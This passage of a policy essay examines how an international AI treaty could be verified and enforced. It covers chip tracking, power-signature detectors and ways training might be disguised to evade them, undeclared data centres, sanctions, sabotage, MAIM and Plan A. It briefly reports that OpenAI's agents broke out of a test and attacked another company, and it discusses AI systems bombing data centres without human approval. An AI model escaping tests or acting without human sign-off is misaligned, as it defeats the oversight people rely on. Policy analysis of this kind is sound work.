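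The re-runs have to happen somewhere that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that the inspectors would supply and operate, within a larger area that the inspected state controls. The state's guards would search everyone who left and might surround the room with metal to block radio signals. A lot of data could go in, but little more than "pass" or "fail" would come out. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve. In a smaller project with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, AISI ran confidential safety tests using security features built into the chips. That project was voluntary, so it did not have to withstand a hostile state.

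#### Telling training from inference

Re-running declared work doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors could compare the site's total power use with what its declared work should need, but a large site could hide a forbidden run within the measurement error. In a year, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would be less than a tenth of one percent of the total, too little to detect with a power meter that was off by one percent. Inspectors would instead have to recognise training by how the workload behaves.

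Chips training a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers but couldn't usefully join a larger training run. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that limiting these connections separates training from inference. The same work mentions a prototype by Amodo that applies such limits to individual trays of chips.

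This is one of the more practical methods, since it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But it wouldn't enforce a low limit by itself, because a single group of 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight months.

Training can also be recognised from the power a chip draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers recorded 930 five-second samples of the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, and an improved version of the software still detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four disguises.

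Software that learns from examples of cheating may fail against a new kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes one earlier experiment in which detection fell to 43 percent for a disguise the software hadn't learned from. Kimpson's own detector learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including five kinds of disguised training. When forbidden training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

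The detector learns from a recording of permitted work, and this recording is the weak point. If inspectors leave out something the operator is allowed to do, the alarm goes off almost constantly, so they will notice the mistake. But an operator that corrupts the recording can make the detector treat training as permitted work, and the inspectors may see nothing wrong. They can test the detector with a known training job, though this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

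Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, more than 2,000 times smaller than the largest models Meta published in 2024. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for hundreds of chips that set off alarms together. Kimpson didn't test this approach, or test the detector against an operator that keeps adjusting its disguise to evade it.

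#### What is ready

A more ambitious plan would attach a secure processor to every AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If anyone tampered with it, the enclosure could destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

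| Method | State of development | Time to go |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras | Ready | None, given access |
| Chips that report their location | Existing chips not secure enough | No firm estimate; needs safer or additional hardware |
| Hashes of outside traffic | Design | A few months for a demonstration |
| Re-running sampled work | Parts tested; no centre that rival states trust | Probably years |
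| Limits on connections | Experiments and a prototype | No firm estimate; small changes to existing technology |
| Power signatures | Laboratory tests on single chips | No estimate |
| Secure processor on each chip | Design | Under two years for one version, then installation |

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied would need years of research and development. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often do without that technology. If inspectors could walk through a data centre, read its code and question its engineers, they could begin with little more than cameras. Inspectors would mainly need the technology in states that refuse this much access, as the United States and China probably would.

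### Sites that nobody declared

These methods work only if inspectors know where the data centre is. The AI Futures Project claims in *AI 2040: Plan A* that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

Even if that figure is right, the remaining one percent is a lot of computing power. In October 2025 the G7 countries and China had the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, so one percent would be 14,000. Those chips could do 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days if gathered in one place. They would belong to thousands of universities and small companies, and no government could quietly collect them all. But a state that got hold of a tenth of them could do the same number of operations in about three weeks.

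The same 14,000 chips would take about six years to do 10²⁷ operations, so the 99 percent figure is quite reassuring if the line is high but not very reassuring if it is low.

The figure also reflects a world in which hardly anyone has a reason to hide a data centre. Companies build large sites because they are efficient, but a state breaking a treaty would accept some inefficiency to avoid being caught. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to spread a forbidden run over several smaller sites, so they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps those with only 5,000 chips.

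#### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips and not rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. The number unaccounted for would be

*U* = *P* − *D* − *W*,

where *P* is the number of chips produced, *D* the number inspectors have located, and *W* the number they have seen destroyed. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips throughout their working lives and might exempt people who own only a few.

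Small errors in tracking chips also matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, they would be missing about 4,000. An international register would also be incomplete from the start, because states and companies have already bought millions of chips that nobody registered. Those chips will wear out, but until then, better training methods will make them more useful to anyone who cheats.

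Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission from an approved source. A hidden data centre would then be useless even if nobody found it. This would be the best answer to hidden sites if engineers could make the mechanism tamper-proof, which they can't yet do with confidence. Whoever granted permission could switch off a country's hospitals and banks by withholding it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

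#### Power, heat and satellite pictures

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and the servers and cooling might double that, so a site with 100,000 of these chips would need about 140 megawatts. It would have a large power connection and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite could photograph, and the warm air might show up in infrared images.

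A site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a hospital, and from above it could be mistaken for almost any commercial building. Those chips can do 10²⁴ operations in a month, so satellites would miss sites big enough to break a low limit. Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement to the six layers because the pictures are less reliable.

#### People who know

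A secret data centre needs buyers, electricians, engineers and guards, and any of them might report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and anonymous channels like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

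Whether insiders expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 0.2 percent chance of talking in a given year. The chance that at least one talks that year is 63 percent with 500 insiders and about 10 percent with 50. A small project run by a security service would therefore be much harder to uncover than a commercial one.

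Intelligence agencies would look for the same projects by intercepting messages, following money and recruiting spies. Their record with secret weapons programmes is mixed. Outsiders learned about Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was running. A year later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. AI projects would probably be harder to detect because, as Scher notes, chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with much of a physical footprint.

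*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by what the suspected state has to allow. Satellites and spies need little or no permission, inspections need the state's consent, and secure chips need rules about hardware. When an agency suspects a building, somebody usually has to go inside to confirm or rule out the suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

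*S*, the time until others see a breach, could therefore be hours or days at a well-monitored data centre but months or years at a hidden one. A state that had already gathered its chips in secret might need only weeks for the forbidden run, so inspectors would have to find the site while the state was still stocking it. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, so they see checking mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

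### Checking that research has stopped

If states agreed to slow the improvement of training methods, inspectors would have to look for computing clusters much smaller than a data centre. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

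Larger experiments are easier to notice. Many ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones at scale. Inspectors might miss the invention of a method but catch the later tests. A two-tier treaty would weaken this check, because states would keep thousands of chips for permitted training and could test new methods during that work.

There are also few people to watch. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to the most advanced AI. He lists 28 possible measures, such as the following:

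- For companies that already do advanced work, full-time auditors could sit in their offices, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An AI program could read all the companies' code and report only the parts that break the rules.
- At declared data centres, inspectors could look for unfamiliar training methods or for models that are answering questions about forbidden research.
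- To find secret projects, inspectors could interview researchers, search premises with an international warrant, or run sting operations against people willing to join.

Some of these checks would be hard to do well. Inspectors would have to know that the program had received all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. The list includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work for screening staff. Scher thinks even a weak signal might justify a closer look.

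A legal ban on advanced AI research would by itself slow progress considerably. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 12 percent a year, even if effort fell only to 10 percent. That would be slow enough to keep a fixed compute limit useful for the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* proposes. But the guess is speculative, as Scher says, and progress might fall by less than effort does. The people who carried on might be the most able, and those working for a government would have no reason to fear its courts.

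If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors will have to look for copies of a model, which are easier to hide than scientists, particularly if the model can run on ordinary computers. But inspectors could read everything a company's AI agents do without raising the legal and moral objections that spying on employees would. These measures would probably stop most companies and universities, which usually obey the law, but they offer much less protection against a government that runs a secret laboratory.

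### Whether a monopoly needs less inspection

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than agreed limits on development. Under limits, states keep their computing power and inspectors have to judge whether each use of it is allowed, whereas inspectors enforcing a monopoly only have to find out whether anyone else is trying to build advanced systems. Barnard and colleagues reasoned the same way about uranium in 1946, when they proposed a plan that would have made any mine outside an international authority's control illegal.

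The claim is strongest if the authority owns all the advanced chips. Any such chip found elsewhere would then prove a breach, so inspectors would not need to know what it was running and could do without hashes, re-runs and power sensors.

In a two-tier arrangement, however, states keep AI for their hospitals, companies and armies. Those systems run on the same chips that could train a forbidden model, so finding a chip doesn't show that a state has broken the rules. Inspectors have to learn what the chip was used for, and for that they need nearly all the methods described above. Whether a treaty bans everyone from training above 10²⁴ FLOP or exempts the authority, inspectors at a national data centre have to find out if anyone there has trained a model above the limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves accept that both kinds of treaty might require tracking chips.

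A monopoly takes less work to check than a treaty that lets states train very large models under safety rules. Inspectors at a national site would only have to measure the size of a training run, not judge whether the model had passed its tests, used acceptable data or carried the right safeguards. Emery-Xu and colleagues rightly say that simple limits are easier to check than fine distinctions. But their claim that a monopoly saves work fails against a flat ban at the same limit, which would require the same measurement.

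Breaches could be easier to prove if the two tiers used different hardware. Scher and Thiergart recommend early work on chips that can run models but not train them. If states had only such chips, any training chip outside the authority's control would be proof of a breach. But states would have to hand over or destroy millions of existing chips and stop training even small models on modern hardware.

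Alternatively, the authority could house the advanced chips itself and rent them to states, so that it could see directly what states used them for. Hospitals might not mind this, but armies would be as wary of it as of sending secret questions to the authority's models.

### Military data centres

Emery-Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in other countries. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves describe as intrusive in their list of treaties. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors also spent thirteen years outside a rocket factory in Utah, while American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. But these inspectors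 were there to check which missiles left the factory, and had no right to study how they were made.

Software is harder to inspect than missiles because inspection can ruin it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting explosives does not weaken them, whereas a hacking tool is useful mostly because its target doesn't know about it. Inspectors who re-ran a sample of an army's AI work might see which networks it planned to attack and how. The shared computing centre is supposed to prevent this by releasing only a verdict, but the army would have to trust the centre with its war plans.

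Inspectors could treat a military data centre as a closed box. They would count the chips that went in, restrict outside connections, and perhaps measure the power supply. They would then know the most computing the site could have done, which might be enough if the site were small. Eighty H100s can do just under 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could exempt about eighty chips, and inspectors could visit the site once a year to make sure that the saved work was gone. An army with 10,000 chips would pass that limit in about three days. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need more than eight years.

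An army that wants thousands of chips under a low limit would therefore have to accept closer inspection or use chips that cannot train models. A third option is chips that need regular permission to work, but few generals would rely on equipment that foreigners could switch off in a war.

A military site is also a good place for a state to hide a forbidden project, because guards, secrecy and restricted access are normal there. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule would be hard to apply to a military data centre, because an army obeying the treaty might also refuse.

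## What happens when a state crosses the line

Once inspectors find a forbidden project, somebody has to stop it before the violator's systems rival the authority's. The test is still S + R < B, meaning detection and response together have to take less time than breakout. The response time R includes the time governments need to confirm the evidence and agree on a response, as well as the time they need to carry it out.

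### Timing two breaches

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, thinks governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave 1.5 percent that a hidden project could use. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Of the nearly four million data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, 1.5 percent would be nearly 60,000 chips and 0.5 percent nearly 20,000.

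Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s, fewer than either estimate allows. It spends a year collecting and housing them, then trains a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month, training takes ten months, so B is 22 months. If the state collects three times as many chips in that year, or better methods cut the required compute to a third, B falls to about 15 months.

The table adds some invented numbers. Governments take three months to confirm the finding and agree on what to do. Sanctions and chip controls then take six months to stop the project, while an air strike takes two weeks.

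| Found in | Response | Detect + decide + act (months) | If B is 22 months | If B is 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | Sanctions and chip controls | 9 + 3 + 6 = 18 | In time | Too late |
| Month 9 | Air strike | 9 + 3 + 0.5 = 12.5 | In time | In time |
| Month 18 | Sanctions and chip controls | 18 + 3 + 6 = 27 | Too late | Too late |
| Month 18 | Air strike | 18 + 3 + 0.5 = 21.5 | In time, by two weeks | Too late |

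Finding the project nine months earlier gains more time than the five and a half months gained by using bombs instead of sanctions. Better methods or extra chips take away almost seven months. Assuming that sanctions work within six months is also generous, since they may never stop a determined government.

Suppose the country that hosts one of the authority's data centres openly sends in soldiers to seize it, and the site has 100,000 H100s and a finished model. The whole world would know within an hour. But if the soldiers found the weights in readable form, the host would already have a model as capable as the authority's, and it could send copies elsewhere in minutes, before any government could respond.

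If the staff managed to erase the weights first, the host would have only the chips. After perhaps two weeks of preparation, it could use them to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a month, so B would be about six weeks. Other governments could take three days to decide and a day to bomb the site, with plenty of time left. Sanctions would be too slow. If the chips also needed regular codes from outside the country, the host would first have to defeat that protection, and nobody knows how long that would take. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the safeguards the authority had built into the site beforehand.

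A state that reached breakout would still need time to turn its model into weapons or political influence, and other governments could use that time to prepare. But they could no longer get rid of the model by destroying a data centre, because copies might be anywhere.

### Withdrawing services and chips

The mildest response is to stop serving models to the violator. The authority could do this in minutes, much as Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A small state whose hospitals and laboratories relied on the authority's models might give up a project it had only just begun. A state close to breakout would care much less, since it would soon have a comparable system of its own.

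Cutting off chips would hurt more states, because few can make their own. Scher and colleagues would back their agreement with export controls on AI chips and on what manufacturers need to make them. But an embargo leaves a state with the chips it already has. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, a violator could easily finish the ten-month run in the example without spare parts.

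An embargo would take effect immediately if chips needed regular permission to keep running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches among the possible controls on data centres, but engineers can't yet guarantee that a state couldn't disable them.

China is building its own chip industry, so an embargo will probably hurt it less each year. The United States designs most of the best chips but relies on factories in Taiwan and on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory slow an American project, though both depend on the United States for their defence.

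### Sanctions and the veto

Scher and colleagues would also use economic sanctions and visa bans. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring other possible AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work. That seems plausible for a mid-sized country that depends on trade.

Sanctions tend to work slowly, even when governments agree on them quickly. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait more than five months later, when an American-led coalition went to war to drive them out. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea had tested five more bombs by the end of 2017.

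Only the UN Security Council can oblige every UN member to apply sanctions, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them. This is why Bernard Baruch wanted no veto over punishment in his 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. The five states can also use their vetoes to protect other states. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria after a UN inquiry found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons.

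A separate treaty could let the authority's members impose sanctions by majority vote, though only members would have to apply them. Countries that sanctioned the United States or China would also lose a large part of their own trade, so many would hesitate whatever the treaty required.

### Sabotage and air strikes

Saboteurs might stop a project without starting an open war. They could corrupt the training data, damage the power supply or make chips fail. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could likewise restart a damaged training run from its last saved copy of the weights. Sabotage would therefore work best against a project with few spare parts and little time. The saboteurs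 would first have to find the site and a way in.

A data centre is a large, fragile building, so any country with modern missiles could destroy one within range. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, cites MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a threat could work against a state with no strong ally and little means of hitting back. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger secret programme. A state that lost a data centre would keep its engineers and their methods, and could start again if it had more chips.

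An attack on a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. The Council could at least order sanctions against India or Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no veto. The United States and China, the two states most likely to build systems above the line, have both nuclear weapons and a veto, so a government that wanted to stop either of them would have to act without the Council and accept some risk of nuclear war.

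### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that great powers could restrain one another without an international authority. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reviews the argument that a great power would use force to stop a rival from developing superintelligence alone, because it would fear for its survival. It would hack the rival's data centres or, if necessary, bomb them or their power plants. If every state expects such an attack, none gains by racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

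MAIM deals directly with the hard cases, since it relies on one great power threatening another. It could also make R shorter, because a state that felt threatened could act without waiting for a vote.

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. According to MIRI, MAIM also assumes that outsiders can recognise and interrupt some level of progress, and that doing so prevents more capable systems. Rivals might not notice a developer that reached a dangerous ability through a better method, without a new data centre or an unusually large training run.

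Wildeford also criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, he, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that powerful states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. The article replies that many American security analysts already understand what is at stake and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. But those analysts would still have to persuade a president to attack a nuclear power over something that has not happened yet.

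Commentators also disagree about who the aggressor would be. The proposal's defenders quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers answers that those words describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government would decide who the aggressor was in its own favour. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

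A two-tier treaty could fix some of MAIM's weaknesses. The line would give states a shared rule about when to act, and inspectors would supply evidence so that no state had to gather it alone. MAIM could then serve as the treaty's last resort. However, a state could apply the same reasoning to the authority and attack its data centres if it believed a rival was taking control of them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient instead. A state has less reason to attack an industry that can survive the attack. Greater resilience might make war less likely, but it would also make a violator's data centres harder to disable.

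### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Under Plan A, states would prepare ways to stop one another, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres close to the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

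If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could cross into Mongolia, and the Americans there would destroy their own chips before leaving. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres in northern Virginia. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the sites should be near the rival because, if they were farther away, the owner might manage to defend them, the two armies might fight over them, or neither side might bother to destroy them.

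Both countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of each other's reach. If the deal collapsed, these chips would return everyone to roughly the balance of computing power that existed before it.

Kokotajlo wants any government that destroys data centres to lose so much itself that none would threaten to do so over a tariff. He gives the example of a Chinese company that develops AI able to learn on the job, which might break the safety methods in use. If the United States found this worrying but not terrifying, it would complain and perhaps impose tariffs or chip controls. It would destroy data centres only to prevent something worse than losing its own.

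The plan also needs countries willing to host the data centres. Kokotajlo expects some to want the money and the influence that would come from also being able to destroy the data centres, and he would look elsewhere if Canada refused. But each additional government with that power could misuse it.

### Forethought's objection

Plan A would slow the improvement of AI methods while letting countries go on building data centres. In July 2026 Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that the pause would store up fuel for a much faster race if the deal failed. On the plan's own estimates, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the extra chips would then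 take

365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and 365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days, or 14 hours, in 2040.

Companies would also have to publish new methods, including ones that regulators considered too dangerous to use. These methods would accumulate, and a violator could adopt them all at once. By then, more companies and countries would have enough chips to join the race.

A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts these speeds, because some steps take time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week, the next one can't use its result any sooner. The 14 hours are therefore better read as a lower limit than as a forecast. Even a month would be alarming, though, if governments needed a week to confirm a breach and another to debate it.

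Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to punish a violator. Fear of retaliation keeps a state from attacking under nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it might keep a state from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own data centres and much of its economy. The Americans might already have copied their weights and methods to a safe place. China would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent, but China has only 8 percent of the computing power in cold storage, compared with 80 percent for the United States.

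Destroying the data centres might not be enough. A violator with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them, so its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo concedes in the interview that the threat could turn out to be a bluff. Under a new president who strongly favoured AI, some American companies might say they saw a safe route to superintelligence, and other governments might be worried, but not enough to ruin themselves. In that case, he says, the United States would go ahead and everyone else would hope for the best. He still thinks this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the risks. However, governments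 that expected the United States to conquer them would destroy the data centres.

This answer relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will not. If they underestimate it, they will leave the data centres standing when they should act.

Forethought would rather stop the building of data centres and chip factories first, and let methods improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies relied on. Kokotajlo calls this plan a reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent a method, and because spare chips would let developers use designs that are safer but less efficient. Forethought admits that better methods would also leak more easily to hidden projects.

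The disagreement matters because neither side expects a deal to be secure. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimated chance of about 50 percent that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Its author puts the risk that a hidden project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 percent. Both figures are personal judgments.

States could accumulate chips in the same way under a two-tier treaty, because they would keep data centres for running permitted systems. A state with 100,000 H100s would need a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. If it had ten million when the treaty collapsed, it would need about seven hours, ignoring the kinds of delay the reader described. A limit on training runs would not prevent that build-up, so states would also have to limit how many chips they owned, or use chips that can't train models.

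### Enforcement by the authority's own AI

Forethought suggests a drastic way to shorten R, in which governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. An authority with the world's strongest systems would be an obvious body to run them. It might also use its AI to break into a hidden site's network and ruin the training run.

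Automatic enforcement would make the threat more believable because a frightened government couldn't call it off, but nobody could stop it if it were triggered by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An authority would have to trust its detectors enough to do without such an officer. It would also have to trust AI systems with weapons after a year in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

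To stop a great power, the authority would need, as well as a better model, a way into networks that the power's own experts had isolated, or weapons that could reach its data centres. Lord Davies wanted this kind of superior force for his international police. The authority would need permission in advance to use it, because a vote after a breach could bring back the veto. It would also have to survive the response, and a nuclear-armed state could destroy a handful of data centres in under an hour. The United States and China would have to grant the authority all these powers against themselves and trust it not to abuse them.

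If members forbade the authority to act, its superior AI would deter nobody, and a state thinking of crossing the line would consider only how other states might respond. The United States and China together could probably stop most countries. If one of them broke the treaty, enforcement would depend mainly on the other, as it does under MAIM.

Members might agree more easily to let the authority defend them without attacking anyone. It could fix software flaws that the violator's system might exploit, and help members protect their power grids and armed forces. A state would then gain less from crossing the line, as long as the authority's systems stayed well ahead. But the violator would still have its forbidden model and could use it on its own population.

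## Whether states would agree and whether the authority could be trusted

An authority could act against the United States or China only with powers that both had granted it beforehand. They would grant those powers only if they expected to do better with an authority than without one. How much a state would gain depends heavily on how strong it already is.

### What a state would have to be offered

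Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 points to a state and losing it is worth nothing. The state believes it has a chance *p* of winning, and a chance *q* that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is then worth

100 × *p* × (1 − *q*),

and the state should join only if the authority offers it more than that. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the leader puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and its rival puts its own at 40 percent. They can't both be right, but governments are often too optimistic.

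| Chance of catastrophe | Leader wants at least | Rival wants at least | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 76 | 38 | 114 |
| 20 percent | 64 | 32 | 96 |

If the authority has 100 points to share out, no division satisfies both states in the first row, but several do in the second. If both states also think there is a 10 percent chance that the authority will end in disaster, it has only 90 points to offer, and no division satisfies both in the second row either. So the states will agree only if they fear the race, judge their own chances fairly accurately and trust the authority.

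Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. A state that can't tell whether it will win prefers rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it wants fewer rules, or rules that only keep others out. Agreed limits may therefore be easiest to negotiate before any state is far ahead.

### The leader and its nearest rival

The United States has the most to give up. It would hand over the best models of companies worth more than a trillion dollars, including tools its armed forces already use. In return it would be safer from a catastrophe and from a Chinese victory. The American government does not seem very worried about a Chinese victory. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind,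 and wants American laboratories to keep their advantage.

Although Oppenheimer told him otherwise, President Truman insisted with similar confidence that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

The United States would also ask what would happen if the authority broke up. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that major powers prefer agreements whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage. The United States could ask to keep sealed copies of its old models as insurance, but China would then want copies too, and the authority would no longer be the only holder of such models.

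China would gain more, because it would get a share in systems it doesn't have and would no longer have to fear an American monopoly. It also wants the United States to stop adding export controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls this "very important for China" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A two-tier treaty could offer China a reliable supply of chips for permitted systems. But the United States tightened its controls in November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

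To join, China would have to give up its chance of overtaking the United States in AI, admit foreign inspectors, and trust a body whose first models, chips and engineers would be mostly American. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that the body was an American project under an international name.

Influential Chinese experts don't want to slow down either. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is compatible with forbidding some systems, though he did not suggest that an international body should hold them.

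### Middle powers and states without frontier AI

Countries such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada would give up the option of building a leading system together, which Abecassis and colleagues propose. Few could build one alone. In return, these countries would gain a vote in the authority, and perhaps a legal right to services that the American government could otherwise cut off, as it did for foreigners in June 2026. The Netherlands could bargain for more than most, since the authority would need chips made on Dutch machines.

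Middle powers would worry mainly about protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that minor powers have accepted limits on weapons because major powers offered them more security than the weapons would. They expect states such as Ukraine to want the technology themselves if that protection weakens. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. A middle power would want the authority's promise to defend its networks to be more reliable than those assurances.

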